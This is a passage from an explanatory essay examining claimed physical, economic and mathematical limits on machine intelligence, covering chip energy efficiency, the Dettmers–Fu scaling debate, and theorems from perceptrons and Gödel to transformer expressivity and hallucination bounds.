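Even with chips at the nearer, 207-fold ceiling, a developer that spent $10 billion on electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour could perform about 10³² operations. That is about 1,000 times the 10²⁹ operations that Forethought projected for GPT-6 by extrapolating from earlier models.

A developer can also use more energy. Forethought estimates that AI chips consumed 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity and that this share could rise 100-fold. Solar power on Earth could increase the total energy supply by another factor of about 3,000. Together these could increase the energy available for AI by roughly five orders of magnitude, even if chips became no more efficient.

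Better algorithms could get more out of each operation. Forethought estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ operations, five orders of magnitude fewer than its projection for GPT-6. It adds another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for possible improvements on the brain's methods and on the material people learn from, and estimates a total of about 12. This is the least certain number in the note. If 10²⁷ operations were enough for a model as capable as the projected GPT-6, the gap with human learning would be three orders of magnitude instead of five. No known law sets a limit on algorithms in general comparable to the Landauer limit.

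The human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, shows that general intelligence doesn't need much power. Over 30 years it uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours. Chips that perform 10¹³ operations per joule would need about 28,000 kilowatt-hours for the 10²⁴ operations in Forethought's estimate, which would cost $2,800 at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour. If the estimate is anywhere near right, developers can't train a machine as economically as a person learns because nobody knows the brain's algorithm, not because electricity is too expensive.

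### Whether the brain is near a physical limit

Some people draw the opposite lesson from the brain, that machines will struggle to match its efficiency. The essay *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* discusses several versions of this claim. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do whatever people can.) If controlling one robot with human-level skill took 10,000 high-end chips, for example, AI systems could hardly run large numbers of robots. At 700 watts each, those chips would draw 7 megawatts, 350,000 times as much as a brain. The essay rejects a more extreme version, which holds that even an all-powerful AI would keep humans around because it could find no better use for their atoms.

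Judged by the Landauer limit alone, the brain is far from maximum energy efficiency. At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts would be enough for nearly 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures per second. Forethought's figure for a lifetime implies about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the brain uses enough energy on each operation to erase almost 7 million bits.

Defenders of the brain's efficiency can answer that Landauer's limit is the wrong comparison. Signals have to travel and be reliable, and in chips the wires already use more energy than the transistors. A nerve fibre has to charge its membrane along its whole length, so a fair limit for the brain would lie well above Landauer's. How far above depends on the minimum energy any device would need to carry signals over the same distances, which nobody has derived.

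How many operations the brain performs matters just as much. If it performs 10¹⁵ per second, it manages about 5 × 10¹³ per joule, five times as many as 2025 chips and about a ninetieth of the limit that Ho and colleagues calculated for 4-bit chips. If the true count is 100 times higher, the brain is already at that limit.

Even then, the brain's efficiency would not cap machine intelligence, because a machine as efficient as the brain could still use far more power. One gigawatt, for example, would supply 50 million brains.

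### Dettmers's case that scaling is nearly over

*Why AGI Will Not Happen* (Dettmers, December 2025) makes the most detailed recent argument that AI is close to a physical limit. The argument depends on the time and energy needed to move data, and hardly at all on Landauer's limit. Tim Dettmers, of Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, is known for methods that let AI models run with numbers stored in fewer bits, so he has spent years working on the kind of efficiency gain in question.

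A chip has to move data to where it does the arithmetic. Smaller transistors make the arithmetic more efficient but help much less with moving data. Dettmers argues that the resources needed to move data grow with the square of the distance. That is why large memories on a chip are slower than small ones built with the same technology, and why memory now takes up most of the chip's area. A manufacturer could easily build a chip with ten times the arithmetic capacity, but it would sit idle for lack of data.

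The figures from Ho and colleagues support this. Fetching a 16-bit number from a separate memory chip takes about 80 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while an arithmetic operation on it takes about 0.15. The chip has to use each number more than 500 times before the arithmetic takes as much energy as the fetching. The capacitance of a given length of wire, which largely determines the energy needed to send a signal along it, also stayed about the same between 2007 and 2022.

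Dettmers then argues that GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, stopped improving in performance per dollar around 2018. Later gains came from features that manufacturers can add only once: 16-bit numbers, circuits dedicated to multiplying tables of numbers, faster memory, then 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. Going from 16 bits to 4 took two halvings, and two more would leave a single bit. In Dettmers's research, going further already meant giving up either computing speed or memory. Manufacturers can still improve how chips are connected within a rack, but Dettmers expects those gains to run out in 2026 or 2027. Dettmers also considers the transformer, the design behind most current models, already close to physically optimal.

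The last part of Dettmers's argument is that steady progress in any field takes exponentially growing resources. As an invented example, suppose each equal step in ability takes ten times as much computing as the last. If computing also becomes ten times cheaper between steps, each step costs the same, say $1 billion. If computing stops getting cheaper, the next three steps cost $10 billion, $100 billion and $1 trillion. Dettmers concludes that there are "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left."

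Dettmers thinks an AI better than any human engineer could fill in gaps in what AI can do but could not set off runaway improvement, because it would face the same costs. Dettmers also counts physical work as part of AGI, and thinks the data for training robots is too expensive to collect.

The argument about data movement is strong. The cost argument has a gap, because better chips had not been offsetting the exponential growth in cost for some time. If energy efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, a tenfold gain takes nine years, and developers have increased the size of their training runs much faster than that by buying more chips. If scaling has depended mainly on spending for years, the end of chip improvements would slow it, but it would continue until investors decided that the next step wasn't worth the money.

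### Fu's reply

Dan Fu, who works at both the University of California, San Diego, and the computing company Together AI, answered a week later with the essay *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. As Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises it, state-of-the-art training runs often use only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could do, and chips answering users' requests often use less than 10%. Fu also expects gains from training with 4-bit numbers, and points out that the models available at the time were built with older hardware and did not yet reflect the largest clusters of new chips.

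At 20% utilization, better software can speed up training by at most a factor of five on the same hardware, because no program can use more than 100% of a chip. That equals 2.3 doublings, or about six years of chip progress at the usual rate. Raising utilization to 40% would be one doubling. There is more room for improvement in answering requests, where going from 5% to 50% would be a tenfold gain.

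Dettmers could reply that the figure is so low because of data movement. A model answering a single user may fetch each of its numbers from memory and use it only once or twice before fetching the next, which leaves the arithmetic circuits idle. Serving hundreds of users together lets the chip use each number hundreds of times. Dettmers makes the related point that large models are cheap to run only for companies with many users. The chip does have idle capacity, but data movement makes some of it unusable.

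Software has since recovered some of it. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) measured the speed of the Chinese model DeepSeek v4 from its release and found significant improvements over the following weeks. But engineers usually get the easiest gains first, and a few weeks of progress on one model can't show how close to 100% they will get.

Fu and Dettmers also disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. In a January 2026 debate on The MAD Podcast, *The End of GPU Scaling?*, both stressed practical usefulness and the spread of AI through the economy. Fu thought AI agents could already help write the low-level programs that determine how much of a chip a model uses. Dettmers had written that month that agents should produce more than 90% of code and text. Someone can hold that view and still deny that AGI will happen, if they define AGI to include factory work and household chores.

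### Separating the physics from the engineering and economics

Very little of the debate concerns bounds:

| Claim | Made by | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Moving data costs energy, and more over longer distances | Dettmers | Physics, though the amount depends on the design |
| Numbers much shorter than 4 bits bring no clear gain | Dettmers | Experiments with current methods |
| GPUs will not improve meaningfully | Dettmers | A judgement about engineering |
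| Steady progress takes exponential resources | Dettmers | A pattern seen in past research |
| One or two years of scaling remain | Dettmers | Economics, and a guess about spending |
| Better software can speed up training at most fivefold | Implied by Fu's 20% | Arithmetic, for a fixed chip and training method |
| Engineers will capture much of that gain | Fu | A judgement about engineering |

Dettmers describes the approaching limit as physical, but his dates depend on the claims about engineering and money. Ho and colleagues provide the only calculation here that resembles a physical ceiling for present chips, which would be reached around 2043 at past rates of improvement. Dettmers may still be right that progress will slow long before then, since engineers often stop well short of a ceiling.

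Dettmers's comparison with biology has the same weakness. He argues that human intelligence has reached a physical limit because a pregnant woman could not digest enough food to support two larger brains. If he is right, the limit is on one species' energy supply and doesn't apply to a machine connected to a power station.

### Hardware since December 2025

Dettmers's "one year" ends in December 2026, and data centre construction has not stopped. In October 2026 the chip analysts at SemiAnalysis (2026) counted 60 gigawatts of data centres being built and expected developers to add 50 gigawatts in 2027. For comparison, Forethought's estimate for AI chips in early 2025 comes to between 3.5 and 10 gigawatts, based on average world electricity use of roughly 3,500 gigawatts. If the 2027 forecast is right, scaling will continue through the second of the two years. AI systems also kept improving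 in 2026, as METR reported in November.

The same analysts judged that Amazon's Trainium had become good for training models as well as running them, and they examined a new generation of Huawei's Ascend chips. Dettmers had expected Huawei's chips to be good enough for running models, so their progress supports that part of the essay.

Other new hardware fits the prediction of trade-offs. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026) describe OpenAI and other laboratories evaluating systems from Cerebras and Nvidia that respond to each user very quickly but handle less total work than GPUs. This trade-off may be profitable because customers will pay more for fast answers, but new chips used to improve across the board.

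None of this shows whether GPUs have stopped improving, because a company can build more data centres even if chips are no better than last year's. A fair test would compare operations per joule and per dollar across generations at the same numerical precision, so that a switch from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers doesn't count as progress. Even at the historical rate, efficiency would rise by only about 29% in a year, so the test will need chips released over several years.

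## Mathematical theorems offered as limits on machine intelligence

People who doubt that machines can match human intelligence have been looking for a mathematical proof since at least the 1960s, because a new kind of chip can overturn an estimate of what chips can do but not a theorem. Six results come up repeatedly, and most disputes about them concern what the mathematics covers.

A theorem that also applies to human brains can't set a limit below human-level intelligence, because brains already reach that level, but it might set one above it. If a theorem is said to limit machines but not brains, its proponents have to identify something that brains have and machines lack.

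A theorem about the worst case also needs a further argument before it can support a forecast, because typical cases may be easier. No known method quickly finds the shortest round trip through every possible set of cities, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Yet in 2006 a team found a tour of 85,900 points and proved it was the shortest, which was possible because practical problems are seldom as hard as the worst case. The post *10 quick takes about AGI* concludes that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI or of people. That goes too far, since encryption relies on problems that seem to be hard in typical cases too.

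### One-layer networks and exclusive-or

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about what the simplest neural networks can compute. A one-layer perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. The best-known function it can't compute is exclusive-or, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

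Suppose that some weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and a threshold *t* did compute it. Each pair of inputs then imposes a condition:

1. Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so 0 ≤ *t*.
2. Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so *w*₁ > *t*.
3. Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so *w*₂ > *t*.
4. Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *t*.

Adding the second and third conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ > *t*, which contradicts the fourth condition. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so no amount of training can find them.

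A second layer removes the problem. Let one hidden unit output 1 if the inputs add up to more than 0.5, and another if they add up to more than 1.5. The output unit subtracts the second from the first and compares the result with 0.5:

| Inputs | First hidden unit | Second hidden unit | Difference | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
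| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The theorem is a true bound on one-layer perceptrons, but it doesn't apply to brains, which have many layers of neurons. Minsky and Papert knew that more layers would help, but they wrote that they expected the extension to several layers to be sterile. They offered this as an intuitive judgement for other researchers to confirm or reject. This unproven limit mattered more for the future of neural networks than the theorem did.

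Their pessimism had some basis, because suitable weights may be hard to find even when they exist. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes a 1992 theorem by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest about networks with just two hidden units. Deciding whether any weights would make such a network classify a given set of examples correctly is NP-complete, meaning it belongs to a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly in every case. But the theorem concerns the worst case, and the examples developers care about are evidently not the worst ones, since developers now routinely train networks with billions of weights by adjusting them in small steps.

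### Gödel's theorem and human mathematicians

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed how to construct an arithmetical sentence *G* for any set of axioms that is consistent (never leads to a contradiction), strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and listable by a computer. *G* amounts to "these axioms do not prove this sentence." If the axioms proved *G*, they would contradict themselves. So they don't prove it, and *G* is therefore true.

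In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas argued that Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows minds to be superior to machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument. It starts with a machine that can prove exactly the mathematical truths a human mathematician can. The machine has its own Gödel sentence, which it can't prove. The mathematician follows Gödel's reasoning and sees that the sentence is true. So the mathematician can do something the machine can't, and the same reasoning applies to any other machine.

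The argument is weak at the step where the mathematician sees that the sentence is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* the machine is consistent, then its sentence is true, and the machine can prove this too. To conclude that the sentence is true, the mathematician would have to know that the machine is consistent and, since it matches her own abilities, that her own mathematical reasoning never leads to a contradiction. Gödel's second theorem states that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, and people have a poor record of judging by intuition whether their own reasoning is consistent. Gottlob Frege spent years building arithmetic on axioms that seemed obvious, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell pointed out a contradiction in them.

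*Mind Mechanism and Materialism* (2025) opposes the idea of machine general intelligence but sets out the replies clearly. One is that people make mistakes, so no consistent system describes them. Another is that a machine can act on trust in its axioms as a mathematician does, by adding a new axiom stating that they are consistent and repeating the process. *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019) notes that Alan Turing and the logician Solomon Feferman both worried about assuming that human thinkers are infallible, and offers a different theorem about cognition that doesn't need this assumption.

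People can be subject to the same kind of limit. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley answered Lucas with a sentence along the lines of "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, but his inability to do so is not evidence of how intelligent he was.

Gödel's theorem therefore applies to human mathematicians too, if their reasoning is consistent and a computer could in principle carry it out. Penrose denies the second condition. Guerzhoy (2026) explains in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that Penrose suggests thinking may be a computational process of some sort, but not one that an ordinary computer could reproduce. That is a claim about the physics of the brain, and no experiment has found such a process.

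The argument also gives no reason to expect machines to fail at the mathematics people actually do. A program that listed every valid proof from the standard axioms would eventually reach every theorem that mathematicians have proved from them. In 2026 AI systems did far better than such a program would. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November, and in December Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, produced by a team of AI agents guided by a mathematician. These proofs don't refute Lucas and Penrose, whose argument concerns one peculiar sentence for each machine, but they show that this sentence matters little to a forecast about mathematical research.

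The time needed to find proofs is a more serious obstacle than the existence of unprovable sentences. Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, set out the argument that finding proofs is inherently difficult because complexity theory shows that the general problem, which covers infinitely many instances, is hard. They then compare this argument with what programs have achieved. In 1996, for example, a theorem-proving program settled the Robbins problem, a question in algebra that had been open for about sixty years. Mathematicians work on only a tiny fraction of possible statements, and the complexity result doesn't show that the interesting ones are the hard ones. If they are, human mathematicians face the same difficulty.

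### No free lunch when every pattern is equally likely

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in the 1990s, sound like a direct obstacle to general intelligence. Averaged over all possible problems, every learning method predicts unseen cases only as well as random guessing.

For example, eight boxes each contain either a red or a blue ball. A learner opens six and finds red every time. The last two boxes can hold red and red, red and blue, blue and red, or blue and blue. If all four are equally likely, the first six balls don't help the learner predict the last two. Predicting red for both boxes gets one right on average, and so does predicting blue for both or tossing a coin for each.

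The conclusion depends on treating every arrangement as equally likely, and almost all arrangements have no pattern. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to fill a thousand boxes with red and blue balls. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ computer programs are shorter than 100 bits, so such programs can describe fewer than one arrangement in 2⁹⁰⁰. An average over all arrangements is therefore practically an average over noise, which no method could predict.

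The world contains far more regularity than that. Guerzhoy (2024) observes in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that a good model exists for any particular computable function, and that a learner's built-in assumptions, called its *inductive bias*, can suit it to the problems it encounters. Image-recognition networks, for example, apply the same feature detectors everywhere in a picture, which helps because a cat looks much the same on the left as on the right. Whether such assumptions work is an empirical question about the world.

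The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists separate no-free-lunch theorems for learning and for optimisation, and cases where free lunches do exist, such as some problems in continuous spaces. All of these results concern methods in general, so they apply to people as much as to machines. The no-free-lunch theorems average over all possible problems, and under that average a child who has burned her hand on six hot stoves has no reason to avoid a seventh.

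The theorems rule out a learner that works well without assuming anything about the world. Designers of general AI don't need such a learner, since humans are evidently intelligent without being one.

### The claim that learning human behaviour is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the most ambitious claim of a proof in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They write that they "formally prove" that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable, meaning that the work needed grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic increase in computing could keep up. They conclude that any AI systems built in the short run are "at best decoys."

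The argument concerns a hypothetical engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes of situations paired with human behaviour. She has to find a program, within a length limit, that behaves acceptably in new situations more often than chance. This target looks very lenient. If one in ten possible behaviours is acceptable, the program only has to score slightly over 10%. The required margin over chance can also shrink as situations take more bits to describe. If the margin is the inverse square of their length, it is one in a million for situations of 1,000 bits.

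Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning. Their proof is a *reduction*, which shows that anyone who could solve it could also solve a problem that computer scientists already believe to be intractable:

1. The known problem is called Perfect-vs-Chance. A source produces strings of bits, each with a yes-or-no label. Either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to find out which.
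2. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning.
3. Give her method the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours".
4. Test the program she produces on new strings. If it clearly beats a coin toss, the labels are predictable. If it doesn't, they are not.
5. Her method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. If no fast method for that problem exists, she can't have one for AI-by-Learning either.

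Guerzhoy accepts the reasoning in general but objects to the third step. The strings in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any source that a fast program could simulate, including one that scrambles its labels with a cryptographic function. Human behaviour is one highly structured source. A method could learn human behaviour and still fail on scrambled labels, so its failure on them doesn't prove that human behaviour can't be learned. The reduction establishes only that no fast method can learn from *every* such source, which Guerzhoy points out was already well known.

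Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour in the proof with image recognition to show that something has gone wrong. The mathematics doesn't change, so the proof would also show that computers can't learn to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, though they learned to do so in 2012. It would even show that they can't learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

A defender of the proof might try to repair it by arguing that human behaviour may contain an unlearnable part, since people can carry out algorithms, including some that scramble information. Guerzhoy replies that people usually do such work with pen and paper, and a learner that could see their intermediate steps might have a much easier task. If the learner can't see them, the task may be impossible but uninteresting. For example, neither a machine nor a human onlooker could learn to predict messages encrypted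 with a secret random key. A repaired proof would need a precise definition of human-like behaviour and an argument that the unlearnable part of it matters.

*How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* (Fortnow, 2026) also helps to explain how learning can succeed on data from hard sources. Fortnow distinguishes sources that a fast program can imitate from the narrower class whose probabilities a fast program can calculate. Training data often come from the first class or from something more complex, while Fortnow treats the models as belonging to the narrower one. The models handle the excess complexity by assigning probabilities to it, much as a weather forecaster can be right about a 70% chance of rain without following every air molecule.

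Guerzhoy argues that nobody has proved human behaviour unlearnable, but doesn't claim to have proved that it is learnable. The reply has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the original paper.

Applying the theorem to people raises another problem. In the 2026 taxonomy, Guerzhoy argues that if no physical process could feasibly produce human-level language, then humans would be an almost impossible accident, unless a central conjecture of computer science (that P and NP differ) is false. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that their theorem doesn't cover evolution, which didn't work by copying examples of human behaviour. That seems right, but AI developers aren't restricted to copying either. They also train systems by trial and error, and could borrow ideas from the brain. Children do learn a good deal of human behaviour from examples, and any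 head start their genes provide has to fit into a genome of less than 800 megabytes.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A stronger set of theorems concerns transformers, which produce each word or part of a word by passing the text so far through a fixed number of layers. The work within each layer happens in parallel, but the layers run one after another, so a model with 100 layers has 100 successive stages whether the question is ten words long or ten thousand.

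Some problems seem to need more stages as they get longer. One example is working out the final order of five cups after a long list of shuffles. The obvious method is to apply the shuffles one at a time. Mathematicians widely conjecture that no method with a fixed number of stages works for lists of every length, unless it uses an enormous number of components.

A transformer that answers in a single pass can compute only functions in the class TC⁰. These are the functions computable by circuits whose size grows moderately with the input but whose depth stays fixed. The circuits can use gates that check whether enough of their inputs are 1, much like perceptrons. *Let Me Think!* (2025) applies this limit to maps. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, a single pass can't determine for every map, however large, whether a route connects two given points. The limit has been proved,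 but the claim that cup shuffling or route finding lies outside TC⁰ rests on unproved conjectures.

The limit disappears if the model can write down intermediate steps, known as a *chain of thought*, and read them back. With the cups, it can write the new order after each shuffle, so that each pass has to apply only one shuffle. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, and later researchers worked out how much the steps add:

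| Intermediate steps, for an input of length *n* | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | At most TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Slightly more |
| About *n* | Every task that needs only a fixed amount of memory, including the cups |
| A fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² | Everything an ordinary computer can do in a number of steps that is a fixed power of *n* |
| Unlimited | Everything any computer can compute |

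Li and colleagues (2024) state in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that with *T* steps, a transformer can reproduce any circuit with *T* components. The last row comes from *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview that finds that essentially all known results for transformers without intermediate steps place them within TC⁰.

Another way around the limit is to run the text through the same layers several times. Suppose a map has 1,000 towns and the input lists which towns are neighbours. In the first pass, the model can join pairs of one-stage journeys to find every town within two stages. The second pass joins those journeys to reach four stages, the third reaches eight, and the tenth reaches 1,024, which is enough for any route on the map. The number of passes therefore needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of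 towns.

Adding blank tokens alone doesn't have this effect. *Looped Transformers* (2026) explains that they enlarge the workspace, but that a transformer with a fixed number of rounds stays within TC⁰ however many blank tokens it has. Looping is also limited. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) shows that a model that repeats its layers can do no more than a circuit whose depth grows with the number of repetitions. For example, ten passes through 40 layers give at most 400 layers of sequential computation.

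Brains face a similar limit when they answer quickly. A neuron takes a few thousandths of a second to respond, so an answer given within half a second allows time for perhaps a hundred successive steps. Nobody can watch a thousand rapid shuffles and immediately name the final order. People, like the models, get around this by taking longer and making notes.

These theorems apply to precisely defined classes of machines, regardless of how the machines were trained. But designers had a clear way around them, as they did with the limit for single-junction solar cells, and reasoning models now routinely write long chains of thought. Merrill and Sabharwal caution that training may not find a method even if a transformer can represent it. Experiments are needed to determine how reliably models carry out long chains of reasoning.

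### Whether language models must hallucinate

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli argue in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) that no language model can ever be free of hallucinations, which are false but plausible statements. They define the truth as a function that gives one correct answer to every possible question, and count a model as hallucinating if it gets even one answer wrong, however much training it has had.

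Their proof uses a technique called diagonalization. Here are three models, their answers to three questions, and a "truth" chosen to make every model wrong at least once:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **4** | 7 | 1 |
| Model B | 4 | **2** | 9 |
| Model C | 5 | 2 | **1** |
| Truth | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The correct answer to each question is defined as the answer on the diagonal plus one, so Model A is wrong on the first question, Model B on the second and Model C on the third. Xu and colleagues extend the table to infinitely many questions and infinitely many models, with each model included at every stage of its training. A slightly different construction makes every model wrong on infinitely many questions.

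The theorem covers every model that a computer could run, but it shows only that each model is wrong about some *possible* truth. The proof constructs this truth from the models' answers, whereas a fact such as the capital of France doesn't depend on what models answer. Xu and colleagues reply that their formal world is part of the real one, but it doesn't follow that the particular truth they construct is part of the real world.

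The paper also gives some real tasks on which models must fail. One is to list every string of a given length made from two letters. For 60 letters there are about 10¹⁸ strings, and a machine printing a billion a second would need 36 years. No person could do it either. If brains are computable, the main theorem also applies to people, so everyone hallucinates by the paper's definition.

Infinitely many mistakes can also matter very little. A model that errs only on questions number 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on never stops making mistakes, but it makes only seven in the first million questions. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), a reply to Xu and colleagues, similarly accepts that errors are inevitable but argues that they can become too rare to matter.

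Xu and colleagues acknowledge two exceptions. A model that always replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, and their main theorem doesn't apply to a model that gets information from outside its training examples, for instance from a database or a search engine.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a much more informative result, because it predicts how often a model will be wrong. The result applies to *base models*, which have been trained only to imitate a large body of text. It assumes that these models are calibrated, which means roughly that statements they give a 70% probability are true 70% of the time.

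Their example is birthdays, which follow no pattern. A model that has never seen a person's birthday can only guess, and will be wrong 364 times out of 365. How often will it have to guess? A birdwatcher can answer a similar question. If 20 of her first 100 sightings were of species she saw only once, there is about a 20% chance that her next sighting will be a new species. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, about 20% of the birthdays a model has to produce will be ones it has never seen. The error rate must therefore be at least

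*s* − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*,

with 99% probability, where *s* is the share of facts that appear once, *N* is the number of training examples and *δ* measures how badly calibrated the model is. For a perfectly calibrated model with a billion examples and *s* at 20%, this comes to 18.9%. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to about 20%, so the bound is very tight. With only 10,000 examples, however, the third term alone exceeds 90%, and the formula rules out nothing.

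An earlier version of the theorem appeared in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). *Innovation* (2026) points out that the 2023 paper's framework has no notion of truth beyond the source of the training text. If the source is Wikipedia, a model counts as hallucinating whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 paper instead separates valid statements from errors.

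The newer theorem's bound covers only models that are calibrated in a particular sense. Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models", and describe a simple system that never hallucinates. It looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know." The bound doesn't cover this system because it isn't calibrated in that sense. Developers also train base models further before releasing them, which often changes their calibration.

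If abstaining is so easy, why do finished models still guess? Kalai and colleagues blame the tests. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers as simply right or wrong and give nothing for "I don't know." Under those rules, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a better expected score than admitting ignorance. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some level *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each mistake. With *t* at 90%, a mistake costs 9 points. A model that is 60% sure would then expect to score

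0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 9 = −3,

so it should abstain, while one that is 95% sure would expect to gain half a point by answering.

Language models make some errors that have nothing to do with missing facts. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and reliably found one. Part of the difficulty is that the models receive words in chunks, in this case D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-V3's mistakes came from an engineering obstacle that DeepSeek-R1 had overcome.

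### What a bound on intelligence would need

Shockley and Queisser calculated a maximum efficiency for a defined class of solar cells. Everyone measures that efficiency in the same way, and experimenters could check the number. A comparable theorem about machine intelligence would need an agreed measure of intelligence, a defined class of machines and a numerical maximum.

| Result | What it limits | Machines covered | Does it bind brains? |
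|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | One simple function | One-layer perceptrons | No |
| Gödel | Proofs of special sentences | Consistent formal systems | Yes, if human reasoning is one |
| No free lunch | Average success over all problems | Every learner | Yes |
| Van Rooij and colleagues | Learning from arbitrary sources | Every fast learning method | Yes, if brains are computable |
| One transformer pass | Functions of ever longer inputs | Transformers of fixed depth | No, though quick answers face a similar limit |
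| Xu and colleagues | Perfect answers under every possible truth | Every computable model | Yes, if brains are computable |
| Kalai and colleagues | Error rate on facts without a pattern | Calibrated base models | No, people can abstain |

The theorems that apply to the widest range of machines also apply to brains, so they can't set a limit below human level. Each of the others applies to only one design or one training method. Only Kalai and colleagues calculate a rate that experimenters could compare with a real system's, and their result limits the system's accuracy on just one kind of fact.

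Finding a measure of intelligence is probably the hardest part of stating such a limit. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, notes that several critics doubt whether general intelligence is a coherent concept, and grants it only for the sake of argument. People who predict explosive growth have the same problem. Thorstad asks what notion of intelligence could make sense of a claim that machine intelligence has grown 33 million-fold in fifty years. He mentions François Chollet's proposal to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience, with a set of visual puzzles as a benchmark. The puzzles have a maximum score of 100%, but that maximum does not limit intelligence itself.

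The most serious attempt at a general measure comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who in 2007 defined a machine's intelligence as its total success across all computable environments:

intelligence = Σ 2^(−*K*) × *V*.

*V* is how well the machine does in an environment, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates that environment. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. This weighting avoids the no-free-lunch problem because simple, regular environments count for far more than random ones.

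Legg and Hutter's measure has a maximum score, which a theoretical agent called AIXI achieves by definition, but no computer can run AIXI. No general method exists for calculating *K*, so nobody can work out the score of a person or of any capable machine, or how far it falls below the maximum. The scores also depend on the programming language used to measure program length, so a different choice of language can change the ranking of two machines.

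In *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope* (2025), the philosopher Luciano Floridi suggests that an AI system can't both be guaranteed free from error and handle a wide range of open-ended tasks. Floridi presents this as a conjecture and credits a colleague with finding mistakes in an earlier formulation. Even a proof would limit only the guarantees a general system could offer, not how capable it could become, since human experts handle a wide range of tasks without any guarantee of being right.

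## Measured failures and capability trends of AI systems

Nobody has proved a limit on machine intelligence, so people who expect one usually argue from measurements. They see that AI systems fail as tasks get longer or harder, or that progress seems to be slowing, and conclude that the technology is approaching its limit.

### Errors that multiply

Suppose a system makes a mistake at each step of a task with probability *e*, and a single mistake ruins the result. Its chance of completing *n* steps is

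(1 − *e*)^*n*.

A system that has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake at each step will complete a 1,000-step task without a mistake 37% of the time, and a 10,000-step task less than 0.01% of the time. In 2023 the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then at Meta, used this reasoning against language models that generate text one piece at a time. He argued that if each piece has some chance of leading the answer astray, long answers will almost always go wrong.

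The formula is correct if mistakes are equally likely at every step, independent, and never corrected. The last assumption is the most doubtful. A typist who hits a wrong key once in every 1,000 keystrokes will make about 500 mistakes in a book of 500,000 characters, but she can produce a clean copy by going back and correcting them.

The same formula can also support optimism. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solved it for the length of task that a system completes with probability *s*:

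length = ln *s* / ln(1 − *e*).

For tasks completed half the time, this gives:

| Accuracy on each step | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps |
| 99% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps |

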